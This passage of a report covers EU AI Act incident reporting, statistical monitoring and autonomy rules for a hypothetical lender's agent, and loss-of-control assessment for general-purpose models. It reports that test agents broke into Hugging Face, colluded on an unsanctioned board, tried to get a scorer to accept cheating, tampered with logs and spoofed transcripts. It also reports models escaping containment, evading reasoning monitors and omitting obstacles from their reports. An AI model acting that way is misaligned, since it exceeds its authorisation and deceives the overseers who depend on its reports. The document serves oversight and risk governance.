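- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission's draft guidance mentions misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. If the agent recommended lower limits for an ethnic minority, the breach of equality law could make this a serious incident even if no software had crashed. A small refund to the wrong person would not be a serious incident.

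The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days if the incident is a widespread infringement or disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

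Reports normally go to the national market surveillance authority. A company that developed both the system and its underlying model generally reports to the Commission's AI Office instead. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. (Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate incident duties.)

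The provider must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The lender can still stop the agent at once. Its engineers should save the agent's version, memory and logs before they repair anything.

The guidance on reporting serious AI incidents is unfinished. The Commission took comments on its draft until 7 November 2025, and the final version was due to apply from August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. In August 2026, Latvia's central bank still listed it as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives the same start dates for reporting as for the other high-risk duties.

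*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes each incident in a single event. Its example is fuel prices in Germany, which rose when sellers' pricing algorithms reacted to one another without any explicit agreement. The assumption of a single event is a problem even for the lender's one agent, because each unfairly low credit limit may look like an ordinary mistake and the discrimination becomes visible only across hundreds of decisions. The final guidance should therefore specify when a provider becomes "aware" of a pattern.

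### How many cases to check

Problems get reported only if somebody notices them, and small samples are unlikely to reveal a change in how often rare errors occur. Suppose the lender wants to show with 95% confidence that its agent opens the wrong customer's file in fewer than 0.1% of cases. It would need to check about 3,000 independent cases and find no errors, because at an error rate of 0.1% the chance of finding none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 200 checks a month, this would take 15 months, and the supplier may well replace the model before then.

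The test is also hard to pass. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has about a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases. The lender could allow one error, but would then need about 4,740 cases. A better option is to have software check that every file the agent opens belongs to the logged-in customer, which covers all cases at little cost.

For small refunds, the lender's assumed error rate is 1%. Suppose staff check 200 random refunds a month, expecting two errors, and raise an alarm if they find five or more. If the error rate stays at 1%, the alarm goes off in about 5% of months. If the rate doubles to 2%, it goes off in only about 37% of months, so a doubling has a one-in-four chance of going unnoticed for three months.

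Larger samples help, but they cost money. At €2 per check:

| Refunds checked each month | Errors that raise the alarm | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Months in which a doubling is caught | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 5% | 37% | €400 |
| 600 | 11 | 4% | 65% | €1,200 |
| 1,200 | 19 | 4% | 87% | €2,400 |

If the error rate doubled, there would be 19 more wrong refunds a month, or about €1,900 in added losses. Spending an extra €2,000 every month to detect the increase sooner makes sense only if the error rate doubles often.

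Pooling results from several months can reduce false alarms without requiring extra checks. If the lender adds up three months of 200 checks and raises an alarm at ten errors, it catches a doubling that lasts all three months 76% of the time, with an 8% chance of a false alarm. Three separate monthly checks with an alarm at five errors would catch it about as often (75%), but with a 15% chance of a false alarm. Pooling is slow, so the lender can add a monthly alarm at seven errors to catch sudden changes. This alarm would go off by chance in fewer than 1% of months and catch a jump to a 5% error rate in 88% of them. The lender should not pool results from different model versions, since a good record under the old version could hide errors under the new one.

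These figures assume the checkers find every error. If they find only 60%, as the lender's clerks did on quiet days, the alarm at five errors catches a doubling in about 9% of months instead of 37%. Worse, if the checkers become careless, the recorded error rate falls and the agent seems to improve. The lender should plant errors in this sample too. It should also spread the checks over every working day, so that a fault affecting all payments shows up on the first day rather than at the end of the month.

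Some monitoring covers an agent's reasoning as well as its results. Narayanan and Nagaraj compare an agent's written reasoning with earlier samples (at least 500 for high-risk agents) to catch changes that have not yet affected the results. In their simulation, a common way of setting the alarm flagged about 90% of the high-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed. A better method removed these false alarms, but only in simulated data, and written reasoning can be misleading. Before relying on any alarm, the lender should test it on an agent known to be unchanged.

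### Rules for raising, lowering and suspending autonomy

The lender should decide how it will respond to an alarm before one goes off, because once staff depend on the agent, a manager can easily find reasons to delay.

Lowering autonomy should require less evidence than raising it, because raising it too early may irreversibly harm customers. If the lender lowers autonomy unnecessarily, clerks do some extra work and customers wait, but the lender can reverse the decision the following week.

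For example, the agent proposes 40 small refunds a month to newly changed bank accounts. A clerk approves each one, and the assumed error rate is 10%. If a new version of the agent seems much better, it would still have to propose about 90 of these refunds in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below the lender's limit of about 3.3%. That would take more than two months. The lender must count errors in the agent's proposals before a clerk corrects them, because a later count would also reflect the clerk's corrections.

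If the agent passes and no longer needs approval, the clerk should resume approving payments after two wrong payments in a month. With a true error rate of 1%, this would happen by chance in about 6% of months, and each unnecessary month of approval would cost €80. If the error rate returned to 10%, the rule would detect this in 92% of months. Somebody would have to check all 40 payments afterwards, which costs as much as approving them, but customers would no longer have to wait.

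The lender must also limit how often an agent can retake a test. An inadequate agent with a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt has a 46% chance of passing at least once in twelve attempts.

The lender's rules might look like this:

| Decision | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Raise autonomy by one level | The agent passes the test for the same action and version, and the controls for the new level work | The manager who owns the risk, with the risk department's agreement |
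| Investigate | Seven errors in 200 checks in one month, or ten in 600 over three months | The service team, which checks more cases within a week |
| Lower autonomy | An investigation confirms the problem, a limit set for that action is reached, or the lender has not yet retested after a change | The manager or the risk department, without the other's agreement |
| Suspend the action | The agent reveals a customer's data or exceeds a fixed limit, the log stops, or the stop button fails | Anyone on the service team, or the software automatically |

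An organisation can lower a system's autonomy without adding approvals. If clerks had to approve all 1,900 small refunds, they would probably miss most of the errors, as they did on busy days in the lender's test. The lender could instead return to the previous model version or have staff handle the type of case in which the errors occur.

Before a suspended agent is restarted, it should have to meet the same standard as for an increase in autonomy. Otherwise, a manager under pressure could restart it because nobody had complained for a day, even though the agent had made no payments that day.

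## Assessing loss of control in general-purpose models

The invented lender's supplier probably didn't develop the language model inside the agent. A few large companies build such models, and they have to assess them without knowing anything about refunds or credit limits. One risk they look for is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

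The lender can list its agent's actions and test each one, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't, because the same model might answer a borrower's questions, write software for a hospital and help run a laboratory. Developers also discover some abilities late, because they train a model instead of programming its skills one by one. A customer with better tools may get it to do things it failed to do in the developer's tests. The harm can also reach people and organizations with no connection to the developer or its customers, such as the Australian agency whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into.

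### How the AI Act identifies the riskiest models

The AI Act imposes added duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its number of business users and, under point (e), its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

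Autonomy therefore matters here, although it doesn't affect whether the lender's agent is high-risk. A model trained with less computing power could still qualify if it works for long periods without supervision. Tools are harder to judge because each customer connects the model to different ones after release.

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
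- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track, document and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on

These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission's AI Office could only engage with providers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to compel them to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

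### From a possible risk to a decision

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how to decide whether a model is safe enough, which Article 55 doesn't. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press, but Meta has not. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties.

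Article 55 of the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards and lets providers use the Code to demonstrate compliance until those standards exist. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) therefore seems too generous in describing compliance with the Code as giving that presumption. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* expects the standards in August 2027 or later.

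A provider that follows the Code first identifies the risks. Loss of control is one of four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, so a provider can't dismiss it as irrelevant to its model. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

The provider then develops scenarios that describe how the harm could happen. Suppose a provider wants a new model to write and test software on the provider's servers. In one scenario, the model leaves its test environment and keeps working elsewhere without anyone noticing. For this to happen, the model must be able to leave, it must be inclined to exceed its task, and the monitoring must fail. The provider can test each of these conditions.

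The evaluations have to bring out what the model can do in practice, including as part of a larger system with tools, because testing the model alone would underestimate its capabilities. The developer also has to consider whether the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. The developer combines the results with other evidence, such as incident reports and user feedback, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. For loss of control, this estimate will be rough because there are few past cases.

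The provider needs acceptance criteria to judge the estimate. The Code calls for measurable tiers of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. In the example, the developer might accept a model that can't leave the test environment even with its best tools. It might accept a more capable model only if monitoring reliably catches every attempt to leave. Under the Code, the provider decides where to set the boundaries between tiers.

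The provider may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it. Before release, the provider submits a model report covering the risks, safeguards and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the full process must happen before major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. But signatories to the code also recognise that they should assess and mitigate risks continuously, "including during development that occurs before and after" a model reaches the market (*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025)).

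### Four responsibilities inside one company

The four responsibilities that the lender could copy for its refunds come from Measure 8.1 of the Code. They resemble the "three lines of defence" that many banks use, with a separate role for the board. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests the head of research for the first line, the chief risk officer for the second and the chief audit executive for the third. If an agent left its test environment, the work might be divided like this:

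| Responsibility | Who might hold it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ownership | The head of research | Stop the test and fix the cause |
| Support and monitoring | The chief risk officer, who doesn't run the research | Look for earlier signs and challenge a decision to restart |
| Assurance | Internal or external auditors | Check whether the process worked and inform the board |
| Oversight | A committee of the board | Question the executives and decide whether their response is adequate |

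The division fails if the risk officer and the auditors depend on the head of research for their information, so reporting lines matter as much as titles.

The European Commission's October 2026 report on these roles analyses the whole of Commitment 8 but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It compares the roles with best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist of what they should do, but this guidance is not evidence that they do it.

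### How developers treat autonomy

Developers also have their own frameworks, which treat autonomy in different ways. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes autonomy in its thresholds for particular dangers. For example, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human involvement, or carry out a new attack from a high-level goal alone (Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026)). A separate category covers AI that speeds up AI research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework addresses loss of control more directly by also covering models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

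A capability threshold is easier to test, but it doesn't show whether a model will stay within its task.

OpenAI's 2026 changes deal more with behaviour and monitoring. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

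OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

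OpenAI's own models may have difficulty passing that test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model it released 13 days before the proposal. The new model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

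### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure their cybersecurity skills. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

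METR investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored (noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they spent several days trying to get the scorer to accept cheating and also tried to tamper with logs.

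The incident disproved several assumptions an assessment might rest on, including that the test environment would stay secure. OpenAI's technical report describes the evaluations as taking place "in a secure environment", but it also lists earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under Measure 8.1, whoever monitors risk should have the information and authority to question whether testing can continue after such signs.

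Another assumption was that the risks from the 1,200 agents would remain separate. Once the agents could communicate, one agent's discovery was available to all the others. An assessor who multiplied the small chance of a single agent escaping by the harm it could do alone would have badly underestimated the danger.

Investigators also couldn't take the agents' records at face value, since METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed.

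Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. To measure those abilities fully, the developer removes safeguards and relies on the test environment to contain a model whose abilities it doesn't yet know. The developer should therefore assess the risks of the test as it would those of a release, starting with the worst the model could do if it escaped.

The investigation was limited because two METR employees and Greenblatt spent only six days in total working at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact the findings. In a statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text. The investigation is far better than an account from OpenAI alone, but an air-accident investigator with legal powers could find out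 more.

Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. It reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*). If each incident was a single run, the rate is below one in 46,000, but a company that performs so many runs can't treat such incidents as negligible.

### The pauses and the shelved release

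A second containment failure followed on September 20, when a research model in training gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. But in mid-November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described training as having resumed "only recently", so the pause may have lasted longer for some models.

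OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and no longer relies on isolation alone. It has also built a control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

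In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its scope and authorisation, or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The company made this decision even though a more capable model might have sold well.

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's own report rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches people's intentions, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how far OpenAI has fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1.

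### Can developers judge themselves?

Developers choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether their models have passed, while competition gives them a reason to proceed. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. Even OpenAI's proposal for common limits, which would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has this weakness. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify them.

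The argument that only developers know their models well enough to set sensible thresholds is a good reason to involve them, but not to let them decide alone. Aircraft manufacturers also know their products best, but regulators still have to certify the aircraft.

Another reply is that developers have made real sacrifices. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause, and shelving a flagship model is expensive. But the pause came after a containment failure. No outsider could have ordered it, and a company that stops voluntarily can restart when it likes.

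Outside evaluators offer a better answer. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that will give them access to unreleased models, training data and staff (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and they can't block a release. California has meanwhile sued the company over its record, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

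Public authorities could verify more, but they need staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that the office's safety unit had just over 40 people. According to The Decoder, METR suggests a different division of work, in which companies would log every case of agent misbehaviour and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigation.

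### The Commission's questions

The Hugging Face attack became an early test of the AI Office's new powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to officials cited in a Reuters report carried by Euronext. In August, the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

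On 6 November, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies do report incidents but the Commission lacks an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies don't always know what their agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

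Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argued that the rules do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This interpretation makes sense as policy, since the exemption was presumably meant for tests that stay inside the laboratory, but its legal basis is less secure, particularly for a research model that OpenAI never put on the market. The Code's commitment to assess risks during development may help, but it is voluntary.

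Virkkunen described the requests as a first step that could lead to an investigation, although some news reports called them an investigation. In late November the Commission was still gathering information.

### What a deployer can take from a developer's assessment

A developer's assessment can help the lender choose a model and decide what to test. If the developer admits that a model tends to leave obstacles out of its reports, the lender has one more reason to check refunds against the payment system. If a developer has published nothing about how its model behaves with tools, the lender could reasonably choose another supplier.

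But the developer's thresholds cover different harms. OpenAI rates GPT-6.1 Terra as Critical for cybersecurity and also suggests using it to enter invoices into accounting software. The rating doesn't measure how many invoices the model gets wrong. On OpenAI's prompts designed to cause errors, Terra's error rate was 16.7% at its lowest effort setting and 4.3% at its highest. The lender would have to test the model on its own refunds, at the effort setting it intends to pay for.

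| Question | What the developer's assessment offers | What the lender still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model cause large-scale harm? | The developer's main evidence, often without independent confirmation | Check who tested it and whether the developer has disclosed incidents |
| Does the model stay within its task? | Results for certain tasks and safeguards | Plant tempting shortcuts in its own test cases |
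| How often does it make mistakes? | Results on general benchmarks | Measure errors for each action |
| What damage can it do at the lender? | Almost nothing | Limit the agent's access rights and payments |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A judgement about systemic risk | Make its own judgement about borrowers |

The lender should also check which safeguards were on during a test. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute's figure for GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks came from a version without OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. A reassuring result might depend on a monitor that the developer runs on its own service but doesn't include in the version the lender buys.

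The lender's supplier has only a limited view of the model's training data and behaviour, as Standard Intelligence points out. The supplier's contract with the developer should therefore require prompt notice of incidents, new model versions and changes to safeguards. The lender needs the same notice from the supplier to know when to retest the agent.
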